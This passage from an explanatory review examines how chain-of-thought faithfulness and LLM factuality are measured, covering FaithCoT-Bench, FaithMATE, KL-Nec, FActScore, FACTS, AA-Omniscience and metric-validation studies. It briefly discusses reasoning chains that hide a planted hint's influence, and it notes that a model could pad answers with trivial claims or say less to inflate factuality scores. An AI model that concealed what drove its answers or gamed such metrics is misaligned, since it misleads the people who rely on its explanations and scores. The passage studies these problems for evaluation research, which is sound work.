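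Annotators also called chains unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong (204 of 393, or 52%) than when it was right (185 of 790, or 23%). Models may be less faithful when they are wrong, for instance because they generate made-up arguments when they lack the relevant information. But the same pattern would appear if annotators judged faithfulness by the quality of the argument. The labels are therefore a careful record of perceived faithfulness, but how closely they match actual faithfulness is unknown.

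*FaithCoT-Bench* tests eleven detection methods, two of them baselines, against these labels. The main measure is F1, scored out of 100, which combines the share of flagged chains that were labelled unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flagged. The table averages the published scores over the four subjects, separately for chains by two small open models (Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) and two commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

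| Method | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge of the whole chain | 72 | 52 |
| LLM judge of each step's soundness | 64 | 45 |
| Mistake test | 52 | 38 |
| Tracking the answer's probability through the chain | 47 | – |
| Truncation test | 45 | 37 |
| Rewording steps | 39 | 40 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 38 | 30 |
| Information shared by question and chain | 38 | – |
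| Removing steps | 37 | 35 |
| How surprising the text is (baseline) | 37 | – |
| Random guessing (baseline) | 40 | 25 |

The language model that judged whole chains came closest to the annotators' judgments. This is unsurprising, because the benchmark's prompt gives it the same texts and almost the same definitions that the annotators used. The result shows that a language model can apply the experts' criteria, but not whether those criteria identify unfaithful chains.

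For the same reason, the poor results of the damage tests are ambiguous. On the logic questions, truncation agreed with the annotators about as often as chance would predict (kappa between −0.15 and 0.13). But truncation tests whether the answer depends on the text, which annotators cannot tell from reading it, so they may be wrong where they disagree with the test.

The benchmark's creators also conclude that stronger models write more deceptive chains, because F1 scores are lower for the commercial models. Part of this drop occurs because F1 depends on how common unfaithful chains are. A coin flip would score 44 if 40% of the chains were unfaithful, but only 29 if 20% were. The commercial models had fewer unfaithful chains, and random guessing also scored 15 points lower on them. The judge's kappa, which corrects for chance, was higher on GPT-4o-mini's logic answers (0.59) than on any other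 model's, although it was lower for both commercial models in algebra.

### Training on one metric and checking the others

Researchers can compare metrics with each other without any labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) did this for highlights on images, using measures of reliability from psychological testing. It found that the metrics could be inconsistent from one image to another, so rankings of highlight methods based on them are untrustworthy.

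FaithMATE, the framework in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), goes beyond comparing scores on fixed texts. If two metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should also improve its score on the other. The researchers had a model write several chains for each question, scored them with one metric, and picked the highest and lowest. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst one. Finally, they measured the change in every metric:

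δ(i, j) = score on metric j after training on metric i − score on metric j before training

The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, one set of science questions and one set of logic questions. The six metrics were truncation, mistake, filler, paraphrase, CC-SHAP and the unlearning test, which removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so the study used it only to measure the results.

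Among the four damage tests, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If the metrics were unrelated, we would expect about 36 in each set. Training on a damage test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the unlearning score improved the other metrics in 47 of 55. The metrics therefore overlap, but not enough for one to replace another. When the researchers trained on the mistake test, the paraphrase score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. They suggest that the two conflict because the mistake test rewards a model for changing its answer when the text changes, while the paraphrase test rewards it for keeping the same answer.

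Some of the agreement may come from how the scores are calculated. The truncation, mistake and filler scores all take the probability of the answer with the full chain and subtract its probability after the chain is damaged. Training that raises the first probability can therefore raise all three scores. On the science questions, accuracy also rose in every configuration, by an average of 6% with one training method and 8% with the other, so training changed more than the models' faithfulness. The link with the unlearning test is more informative, because that test changes the model's weights and has the altered model answer without a chain. On the science questions, training on the filler score achieved about 83% of the improvement in the unlearning score that direct training did, but the improvement was small, at 0.040 on a 0 to 1 scale.

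A published example suggests what the training changed. Qwen had to choose a good strategy for improving health, given the fact that rest is good for health. Before training, it chose "a spa trip" but wrote that a spa's main benefit might not amount to better health. After training, it cited the fact about rest and concluded that the spa fitted best. The new reasoning supports the answer better, and a reader would probably find it more convincing. It is harder to say whether it more accurately describes what produced the answer.

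Large gains on some metrics can come with losses on others. In one experiment, FaithMATE merged a Llama model trained on truncation with one trained on the filler test. The truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, while the paraphrase score moved further from its ideal of zero, from −0.02 to −0.04. A developer who reported only the truncation score could claim to have tripled faithfulness. FaithMATE does not claim to test whether any of the metrics is valid, and its results can't show this, because metrics that share a flaw would also improve together.

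### A metric that ranked two models the wrong way round

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, validated their own metrics by comparing two models. They reason that if a chain of thought is faithful, information in the prompt should reach the answer through the chain and not by a direct shortcut. One of their metrics, KL-Nec, measures how necessary the chain is:

KL-Nec = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

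P is the prompt, C is the chain, and A is the answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities when it can access the chain while producing the answer and its probabilities when that access is blocked. A high value means that the answer depends on the chain.

Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 difficult science questions with planted hints, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four LLM judges decided whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's chains did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so Jia and colleagues treated Qwen as the more faithful model. Two kinds of metric gave the same order. One measures how uncertain the answer remains for another model that sees only the chain, and the other compares how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt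 and in the chain. But KL-Nec was significantly lower for Qwen, the reverse of the expected order. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable on its own.

The metric may instead measure a different property. Suppose a prompt hints at option B, and the model writes that it is choosing B because of the hint. That chain is honest, but the model could also choose B without it because the hint is still in the prompt. If the probability of B is 0.95 with the chain and 0.90 without it, and there is only one other option, KL-Nec is 0.02. If the probability without the chain is 0.50, KL-Nec is 0.49, even if the chain never mentions the hint. The judges assessed whether the chain disclosed an influence, while KL-Nec measures whether the answer depended on the chain, so a model can do well on either and badly on the other.

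Agreement with the judges is also limited evidence for the other metrics, because only two models were compared. A metric unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking two models in the same order as the judges. The differences between the models were statistically significant over many questions, but they could reflect something other than faithfulness. For example, the chain-sensitivity metric adds up the effects of all the words in the chain, so a model that writes longer chains could score higher for that reason alone. The judges' ranking may also depend on which judges are used, since Young found that changing the classifier altered the ranking of 12 models.

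Jia and colleagues also found a problem with a related metric, which measures how much the answer changes when the model is given the chain without the prompt. In a model they had trained to repair code, the metric's value depended heavily on the model's confidence in its answer. Well-trained models are often nearly certain, so comparisons between them could mostly reflect differences in confidence. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the sensitivity metrics, but consider the others useful when a model's weights are unavailable.

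### Which metrics to rely on, and for what

Four damage tests appear in more than one of these studies, and their order changes from one to the next:

| Metric | Edited models (0.5 is guessing) | Expert labels, open models (guessing scores 40) | Effect of training on it on the unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.74 | Not tested | +0.040 |
| Truncation | 0.63 | 45 | +0.033 |
| Mistake | 0.52 | 52 | +0.010 |
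| Paraphrase (rewording) | 0.48 | 39 | +0.021 |

The last column covers the science questions. The mistake test agrees best with the experts, but it performs close to chance on the edited models, and training on it improves the unlearning score least. This is possibly because experts look for broken arguments, and a model that answers from a broken argument may also respond differently to an inserted mistake. On the logic questions, truncation had the weakest effect on the unlearning score, so the ranking in that column also depends on the questions used.

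For highlights, the evidence supports using comprehensiveness and sufficiency to check that a method does better than noise, but not to decide which of two methods is more faithful when their scores differ only slightly. For chains of thought, the graded filler score is the best-supported choice for checking whether an explanation fits information in the prompt. An LLM judge is suitable for predicting what a careful reader would object to, such as gaps and contradictions. A planted hint is still the more direct test of whether a model discloses a particular influence, but neither *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* nor FaithMATE includes this test. FaithMATE leaves it out because the results depend on how someone decides that a chain has acknowledged the hint.

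None of these metrics is accurate enough to establish whether a single explanation is faithful. Even on the edited models, where conditions favoured it, the filler test ranked roughly one pair of explanations in four in the wrong order. That evaluation also compared two explanations, whereas the refused loan applicant has only one letter, and no study has established what score a faithful letter should get.

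A stronger test would use a model whose reasons researchers have confirmed from its behaviour. They could train a lender's model to reject applications from certain postcodes, then change the postcode and the income on thousands of applications to check that only the postcode matters. A valid metric should then score "postcode" above "low income" as the explanation for a rejection, even though the prompt never states the rule and most readers would find "low income" more convincing. Chan and colleagues suggested a similar test for highlights, using a model simple enough for people to read its reasons directly, such as a linear regression.

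## How factuality is measured

Factuality is easier to measure than faithfulness because statements can be checked against evidence outside the model. Researchers still have to decide what counts as one statement, what evidence to check it against, and how to score a refusal to answer. Each decision can change a model's score considerably.

Researchers measure factuality differently in three set-ups. In a short-answer test, a model answers questions such as "In which year did Marie Curie win her first Nobel Prize?", and a grader compares each reply with a known answer. A long answer, such as a biography, has no single correct wording, so researchers split it into claims and look for evidence on each one. When a user supplies a document for the model to summarise or answer questions about, the document is the evidence, so the score measures factual consistency with that document.

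### Splitting an answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the best-known claim-by-claim metric, FActScore, in 2023. They had models write biographies and checked each claim against Wikipedia. In 2024, Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SAFE, which covers more topics and gathers evidence through Google Search. Both metrics use language models for most of the work of splitting text into claims and checking them.

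Suppose a model writes this biography, which contains one false claim:

"Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist born in Warsaw. She moved to London in 1891 to study. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911."

The method has five steps:

1. Split the text into short claims. Here there could be six: she was a physicist, she was a chemist, she was born in Warsaw, she moved to London in 1891 to study, she won the physics prize in 1903, and she won the chemistry prize in 1911.
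2. Make each claim self-contained. "She moved to London in 1891 to study" becomes "Marie Curie moved to London in 1891 to study", because a search for the original wording could return anyone.
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim, such as passages from an encyclopedia or search results.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim. It will show that Curie moved to Paris, so the fourth claim fails.
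5. Aggregate the verdicts. Five of the six claims have support, so the score is 5/6, or 83%.

The result depends on the evidence as well as the text. For example, the biography could correctly add that Curie and her husband spent their honeymoon cycling, but the retrieved passages might not mention it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting false or unsupported output, distinguishes claims that the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves undetermined. A score that counts only supported claims would treat the true claim about the honeymoon the same as the false claim about the move to London.

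### Finer splits and trivial claims

The count of six claims depends on how the biography is split. A finer split could divide the sentence about London into three claims: that Curie moved abroad in 1891, that she moved to London, and that she moved to study. It could also separate the subject of each Nobel Prize from its year. The biography would then contain ten claims, and only the one about London would be false.

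| Unit of scoring | Units | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole biography | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Sentence | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Claim | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Finer claim | 10 | 9 | 90% |

All four scores are for the same text with the same mistake. Belikova and Rykov conclude that claim-level results are not interchangeable when researchers split text into claims by different rules, even if they verify the claims in similar ways.

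Splitting can also hide an error completely. "After winning the 1903 prize, Curie moved to Paris" gives the events in the wrong order. But if the splitter produces "Curie won a prize in 1903" and "Curie moved to Paris", both claims are true and the sentence gets a perfect score.

A model can raise its score by adding statements that are hard to get wrong. If the biography also said that Curie was a person, was a woman, was a scientist and had a career, nine of its ten claims would be supported, and its score would rise from 83% to 90%. The reader would learn nothing new, and the mistake would still be there. A model can also raise its score by saying less. If it wrote only "Marie Curie was a physicist", it would score 100%.

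Wei and colleagues address very short answers with a measure called F1@K. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims that a reader would want, then:

- precision = S / (S + N)
- recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S is 0

With K = 10, the one-claim biography has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so its F1@K is 0.18. The original biography has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1@K of 0.63. The padded version scores 0.90 because the four trivial claims raise both precision and recall. F1@K therefore removes the reward for saying too little but increases the reward for padding.

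Filters can limit this. SAFE discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, and VeriScore, a metric from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims. Neither filter clearly excludes "Marie Curie was a scientist", which is relevant and easy to verify. Filtering also changes the denominator, so two metrics that give the same verdict on every claim they share can still produce different scores if one discards more claims.

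In 2026, Belikova and Rykov still cite FActScore and VeriScore as examples of claim-level evaluation. But benchmarks that rank many models often give one verdict for the whole response, which avoids counting claims. This test is much stricter for long answers. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, a response with 20 claims has only a 67% chance of containing no unsupported claim (0.98²⁰). The same model's claim-level score would be 98%.

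### Checking a text against a supplied source

Older metrics compare the words of a model's output with those of a reference text. Suppose a bank's file contains the sentence "The bank approved the loan in March", and a model summarises it as "The bank refused the loan in March". Six of the seven words match, but the summary reverses the decision. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of fact-checking research, points out that neither word overlap nor closeness in meaning measures factual correctness.

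Entailment models suit the task better because they are trained to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Given the bank's file and the summary, such a model should assign a high probability to contradiction. Many of these models accept only short inputs, so a common solution is to compare each summary sentence with each source sentence and keep the best match. This can miss support spread over several sentences. If one source sentence says that Curie left Warsaw in 1891 and the next says that she settled in Paris that year, neither alone implies that she moved from Warsaw to Paris in 1891.

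Question-based checks turn parts of the output into questions. From "Curie moved to London in 1891", a model might generate "Where did Curie move in 1891?", with "London" as the expected answer. A second model then answers the question from the source. If it answers "Paris", the mismatch shows the error. The check covers only the details the questions ask about, so asking only "Why did Curie move in 1891?" would miss the error about London. It also needs a reliable way to compare answers, since "Paris" and "the French capital" should count as the same.

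An LLM judge can read the whole source and response together, and its prompt can define what counts as support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses LLM judges partly because specialised classifiers either could not take long inputs or could not do the necessary reasoning. But LLM judges also make errors, and they tend to favour their own output.

### The judges in Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks

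FACTS Grounding contains 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request, and an instruction to use only that document. Its first version used three models from different companies as judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge classified a response as accurate only if the prompt supported every claim that needed support, so even a true claim could fail a response if the prompt didn't support it.

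The researchers calculated the percentage of responses that each judge accepted and averaged the three percentages. If the judges accepted 80%, 74% and 68% of a model's responses, the model would score 74%. A response that two of the three judges accept earns two-thirds of a point, instead of the full point it would earn under a majority vote. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's bias toward its own company's model, but it cannot correct an error that all three judges make.

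A vague response could pass this test without helping anyone. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this response, but the response doesn't answer the question. The judges therefore also checked whether each response addressed the request, and any response that failed this check counted as inaccurate.

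An updated version of Grounding, with improved judges, is now one of four parts of a larger suite, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. The other parts test answers about images, answers from memory, and answers that a model finds with a search tool.

The image test combines two verdicts rather than several judges' opinions. People first wrote a list of facts for each question and marked some as essential. An automated judge then checks whether the response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. A response must pass both checks. For example, one model's description of an alphabet mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was white and inside the mural. The signature was actually black and below the mural.

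A model's rank can depend on whether a benchmark checks for missing facts or false statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage check on 67.7% of questions and GPT-5 on 59.9%, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often, at 64.7% against 58.8%. Gemini scored slightly higher when a response had to pass both checks, with 46.9% against 44.1%.

The overall FACTS score is the plain average of the four parts. These are some of the results from December 2025, in percent:

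| Model | Grounding | Images | Memory | Search | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 64.6 | 50.5 |

Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-4.1 have almost the same overall score, but Claude did much better with a document (grounding) and GPT-4.1 from memory. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts should therefore look at the grounding score. Cheng and colleagues advise looking at each part of the score separately.

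Claude's score of 30.6% on the memory test is also ambiguous. It is the share of questions answered correctly, so declining to answer lowers it as much as inventing an answer does. The score alone does not show how many of the other 69.4% of questions Claude answered falsely.

### Refusals and the choice of denominator

Suppose a model faces 100 short questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 20. There are at least three ways to calculate its error rate:

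| Denominator | Calculation | Error rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20 / 100 | 20% | How often someone who asks a question gets a wrong answer |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 20 / 80 | 25% | How often an answer is wrong |
| Questions not answered correctly | 20 / 40 | 50% | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

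The last of these is the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It now has 3,000 private questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods. Models answer in their own words, without tools, and get one attempt at each question.

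Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the exact definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

Partly correct answers are included in the denominator but do not count as hallucinations. The benchmark also reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score from −100 to 100. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect answers, per 100 questions. Refusals neither add nor subtract points. The model in the example above has an accuracy of 60% and a net score of 40.

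In fall 2026, the hallucination rates of leading models varied widely. The figures below for the Claude and Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026). "Effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column is calculated from the other figures, as is the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, using its net score of 48.

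| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | About 65–79% | 59% | About 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 58% | 11% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 48% | 4% | About 2% |

The range for GPT-6.2 Astra reflects its rank, since only Claude Fable 5.2, at 79%, had a higher accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to at most about a fifth of the questions, so its hallucination rate of 59% doesn't mean that most of its answers were false. The questions are also harder than average, because Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the benchmark in October and removed those that models had largely mastered. The percentages therefore don't show how often these models are wrong in everyday use.

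The two Gemini models gave far fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 by either measure, but also gave fewer right ones. The better choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. A model that attempts more questions may suit someone who can check its answers quickly, while people who will act on an answer without checking it may prefer a refusal.

A model can make fewer mistakes and still have a higher hallucination rate, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model gets wrong or declines. At max effort, Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, compared with about 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable got wrong or declined only 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, higher than the 50% for Opus. As a model learns more, that set of questions gets smaller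 and probably harder.

Conversely, a model can have a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. On Artificial Analysis's current list, LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Effort settings also matter. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort and 11% with high effort. The high-effort rate is based on roughly 1,260 questions that the model did not answer correctly, which gives a margin of error of about two points, so the difference is probably real. Someone who compares models without checking their settings could mistake an effect of effort for a difference between the models.

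Because each measure can reward a different strategy, it helps to compare the model from the example with two extreme ones. Suppose that a model which never refuses would guess two of the 20 declined questions correctly:

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines some questions | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 50% | 40 |
| Never declines | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62% | 100% | 24 |
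| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The model that always guesses ranks first on accuracy, while the one that always declines ranks first on hallucination rate. The model that declines some questions has the best net score, which deducts one point for each wrong answer, and it would still rank first with any penalty from about 0.11 to 3 points. With a penalty above 3 points, which might suit some medical questions, the model that always declines would rank first.

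Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Under these weights, the model that declines some questions would earn 8.5 of the 15 available points, the one that never declines would earn 6.2, and the one that always declines would earn 5, a third of the total.

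## How factuality metrics are validated

Leaderboards such as FACTS report how often models make false or unsupported statements, but language models also do most of the judging and can make mistakes. To check how reliable a metric is, researchers usually run it on texts that people have labelled and measure how often it agrees with their labels.

Human labels have a firmer basis for factuality than for the faithfulness of explanations, because a person checking a summary can look in the article for the sentence that supports it. Annotators still misread articles and interpret instructions differently, but others can find their mistakes by checking the same article.

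### Collections of labelled texts

Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, combined 11 labelled datasets covering summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. They converted every label to a yes or no on whether the text was consistent with its source, which gave about 105,000 examples. In one example, an article reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly died at 92, but the summary gives her age as 87. The labels do not record whether a statement is true of the world, because Honovich and colleagues think the answer depends partly on the judge's own knowledge and beliefs.

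Earlier studies had mostly compared a metric's average score for each text-generating system with the average human rating. As with plausibility and faithfulness, a correlation across systems need not hold for individual texts, so *TRUE* reports the AUROC over individual texts. Of the 12 metrics it tested, large entailment models and question-based checks did best, and combining them did better still. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with averages in a commercial LLM judge that scored models' interpretations of interviews with teachers. The judge's average scores followed the broad direction of human ratings from model to model, but its scores for correctness and grounding in the source often diverged from people's ratings of single excerpts.

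The rules for assigning yes-or-no labels differ between summary datasets. In SummEval, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top mark. In QAGS, each sentence needs only a majority of three annotators. A summary that one of three annotators doubted would therefore fail under SummEval's rule but could pass under QAGS's.

Older collections consist largely of summaries by systems that predate today's language models. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, point out that newer models make different kinds of errors, so a metric that did well on the old texts may do worse on new ones. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, combined datasets of language models' output into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. They used it to show that a checker with 770 million parameters could match GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth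 of the cost. The benchmark's leaderboard ranks metrics by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims flagged) / 2

If 90% of a dataset's claims are supported, a metric that accepts every claim is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

### Equal scores, different errors

Two metrics can have similar balanced accuracy and disagree about most of the claims they flag. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five metrics on the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, splitting one dataset into four parts to make 14 in total. The two best metrics were GPT-4 Turbo, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.2%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter checker, with 77.4%. Yet on 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of these two metrics were flagged by both. A developer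 who reads the flagged claims to find a system's weaknesses could reach different conclusions with each metric.

The two metrics also made opposite kinds of errors. On a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and flagged 53% of the unsupported ones. For Bespoke-MiniCheck, the two percentages were nearly reversed. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%.

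Metrics with similar accuracy can give different estimates of how often a system makes unsupported claims. On one set of dialogue summaries, all five metrics had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the systems' error rates by as much as 12.9 percentage points, while two smaller checkers overestimated them. When a single unsupported sentence made the whole summary count as a failure, GPT-4 Turbo's largest underestimate was 29.8 points. On RAGTruth, another dataset, the metrics consistently overestimated the error rates, so users cannot assume in advance that a metric is too strict or too lenient.

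Part of the problem is that the metrics rely heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, they flagged only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording overlapped most with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that used different words. A system that copies a sentence and changes one figure may therefore score better than one that paraphrases it correctly.

### How a metric can reverse a ranking

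Suppose system A paraphrases its sources and makes an error in 10% of its outputs. System B copies long passages, sometimes with a small but important change, and makes an error in 20% of its outputs. The metric catches 70% of A's errors but also flags 10% of its correct outputs. It catches only 50% of B's errors, because they look so much like the source, and flags 5% of its correct outputs. For 1,000 outputs from each system, the results are:

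| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error | 100 | 200 |
| Errors the metric catches | 70 | 100 |
| Correct outputs the metric flags | 90 | 40 |
| Reported error rate | 16% | 14% |

The metric ranks B first, although B is wrong twice as often. Its balanced accuracy is 80% on A's outputs and 72.5% on B's, so neither figure gives much warning. In general, if c is the share of errors the metric catches and f is the share of correct outputs it flags:

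reported rate = f + (c − f) × true rate

If c and f were the same for both systems, and c were larger than f, the system with more errors would have the higher reported rate, apart from sampling noise. The ranking can reverse only because c or f differs between the systems.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 10% for A and (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 20% for B. But researchers have to label outputs from both systems to learn these values of c and f. If they measured c and f only on A and applied them to B, the corrected rate for B would be (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.60, or about 7%, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 14%.

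Godbole and Jia tested this correction on RAGTruth by measuring c and f on one system and applying them to five others. The average error in the estimated rates fell from 14.4 to 7.2 points on one of the four parts of the data, but rose from 3.9 to 15.3 on another. A simpler remedy, which worked on all four parts, was to set the metric's cut-off for flagging a claim so that the estimated error rate matched the human one on the labelled system. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy instead made the estimates worse on all four parts, so tuning a metric for the leaderboard can make it less useful for measuring error rates.

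In their results for eight datasets with enough systems to compare, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck misjudged 20%, either by reporting a significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that the labels showed. No metric rated a system significantly better when the labels showed it was significantly worse. However, each dataset contained at most six systems, and most pairs were too similar to distinguish, so there were few chances for such a reversal to appear.

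### Results that do not carry over

A metric's agreement with people on one dataset is a poor predictor of its agreement on another. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics – The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several metrics with human labels on Begin, a benchmark of dialogue based on supplied text, and HaluEval, which contains both dialogue and question answering. Guessing would score about 0.5.

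| Metric | Begin (three parts) | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.71–0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Critic (a classifier trained on dialogue) | 0.74–0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Q² (question-based check) | 0.56–0.76 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| UniEval consistency (a trained evaluator) | 0.43–0.65 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 and Critic return only a yes or no, so their scores use a different formula from those of the other two metrics. Comparing datasets within a row is therefore safer than comparing metrics within a column. Critic matched GPT-4 on Begin but was no better than chance on HaluEval, even on dialogue, the kind of text it was trained for.

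Some results made a metric look better than it was. On two parts of Begin, the UniEval evaluator's correct verdicts overlapped heavily with those of much better metrics, because most of the texts were unsupported and UniEval, at its best cut-off, classified every text as unsupported.

Kulkarni and colleagues also applied the metrics to the output of 37 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. The trend with model size depended on the metric. The Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores for similarity to the source but good scores from GPT-4. Nobody labelled these outputs, so this larger experiment shows that the metrics disagree but not which is right.

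Errors in a metric can also spread to the tools researchers test with it. Hallucination detectors, for instance, try to predict whether an answer is wrong, sometimes from the model's uncertainty. To test these detectors, many researchers label answers automatically with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) examines the common rule that an answer is wrong if its ROUGE score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Shakespeare" and the model answers "William Shakespeare was the author of that play". One of the eight words matches, so precision is 1/8, recall is 1, and the ROUGE score is 2 × 0.125 / 1.125 = 0.22. The rule therefore labels this correct answer a hallucination because it is a full sentence.

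Three people checked 200 answers from a Mistral model, including many on which ROUGE and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, had disagreed. ROUGE and the judge each flagged as wrong 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But people considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged to be wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge flagged. These figures exaggerate how often ROUGE fails on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many disputed ones.

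The choice of labels changed which detector seemed best. These are AUROC scores for four detectors on the Mistral model's answers to one set of questions:

| Detector | With ROUGE labels | With the LLM judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (internal states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (internal states) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own answer) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
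| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies between attempts) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moved from last of the four to first. The abstract reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but that figure divides the change by the lower score. Measured from the original score, the drop is 31%. Some detectors did slightly better with the judge's labels, particularly on a Llama model's answers. Janiak and colleagues also found that detectors that used only answer length often matched the sophisticated ones. With ROUGE labels, a detector can do well by recognising long answers, whether or not they are wrong. The judge's labels are better, but people disagreed with about a quarter of its flags in the checked sample.

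### Tests with deliberate alterations

Researchers can test metrics on errors they create, rather than on errors made by models. For *BUMP* (2022), people edited news summaries to introduce exactly one error into each. This produced 889 pairs of summaries that differ only in that error, so a good metric should score the edited summary lower. The metrics that best separated good summaries from bad ones overall were not always the most consistent at ordering these pairs. An overall comparison mixes summaries of different articles, whose scores differ partly for reasons unrelated to errors.

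Ramprasad and Wallace altered texts in ways that should change a factuality metric's score and in ways that should not. They tested a question-based metric (QuestEval), an entailment metric (SummaC), three trained models (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) and GPT-4o-mini prompted to give a score.

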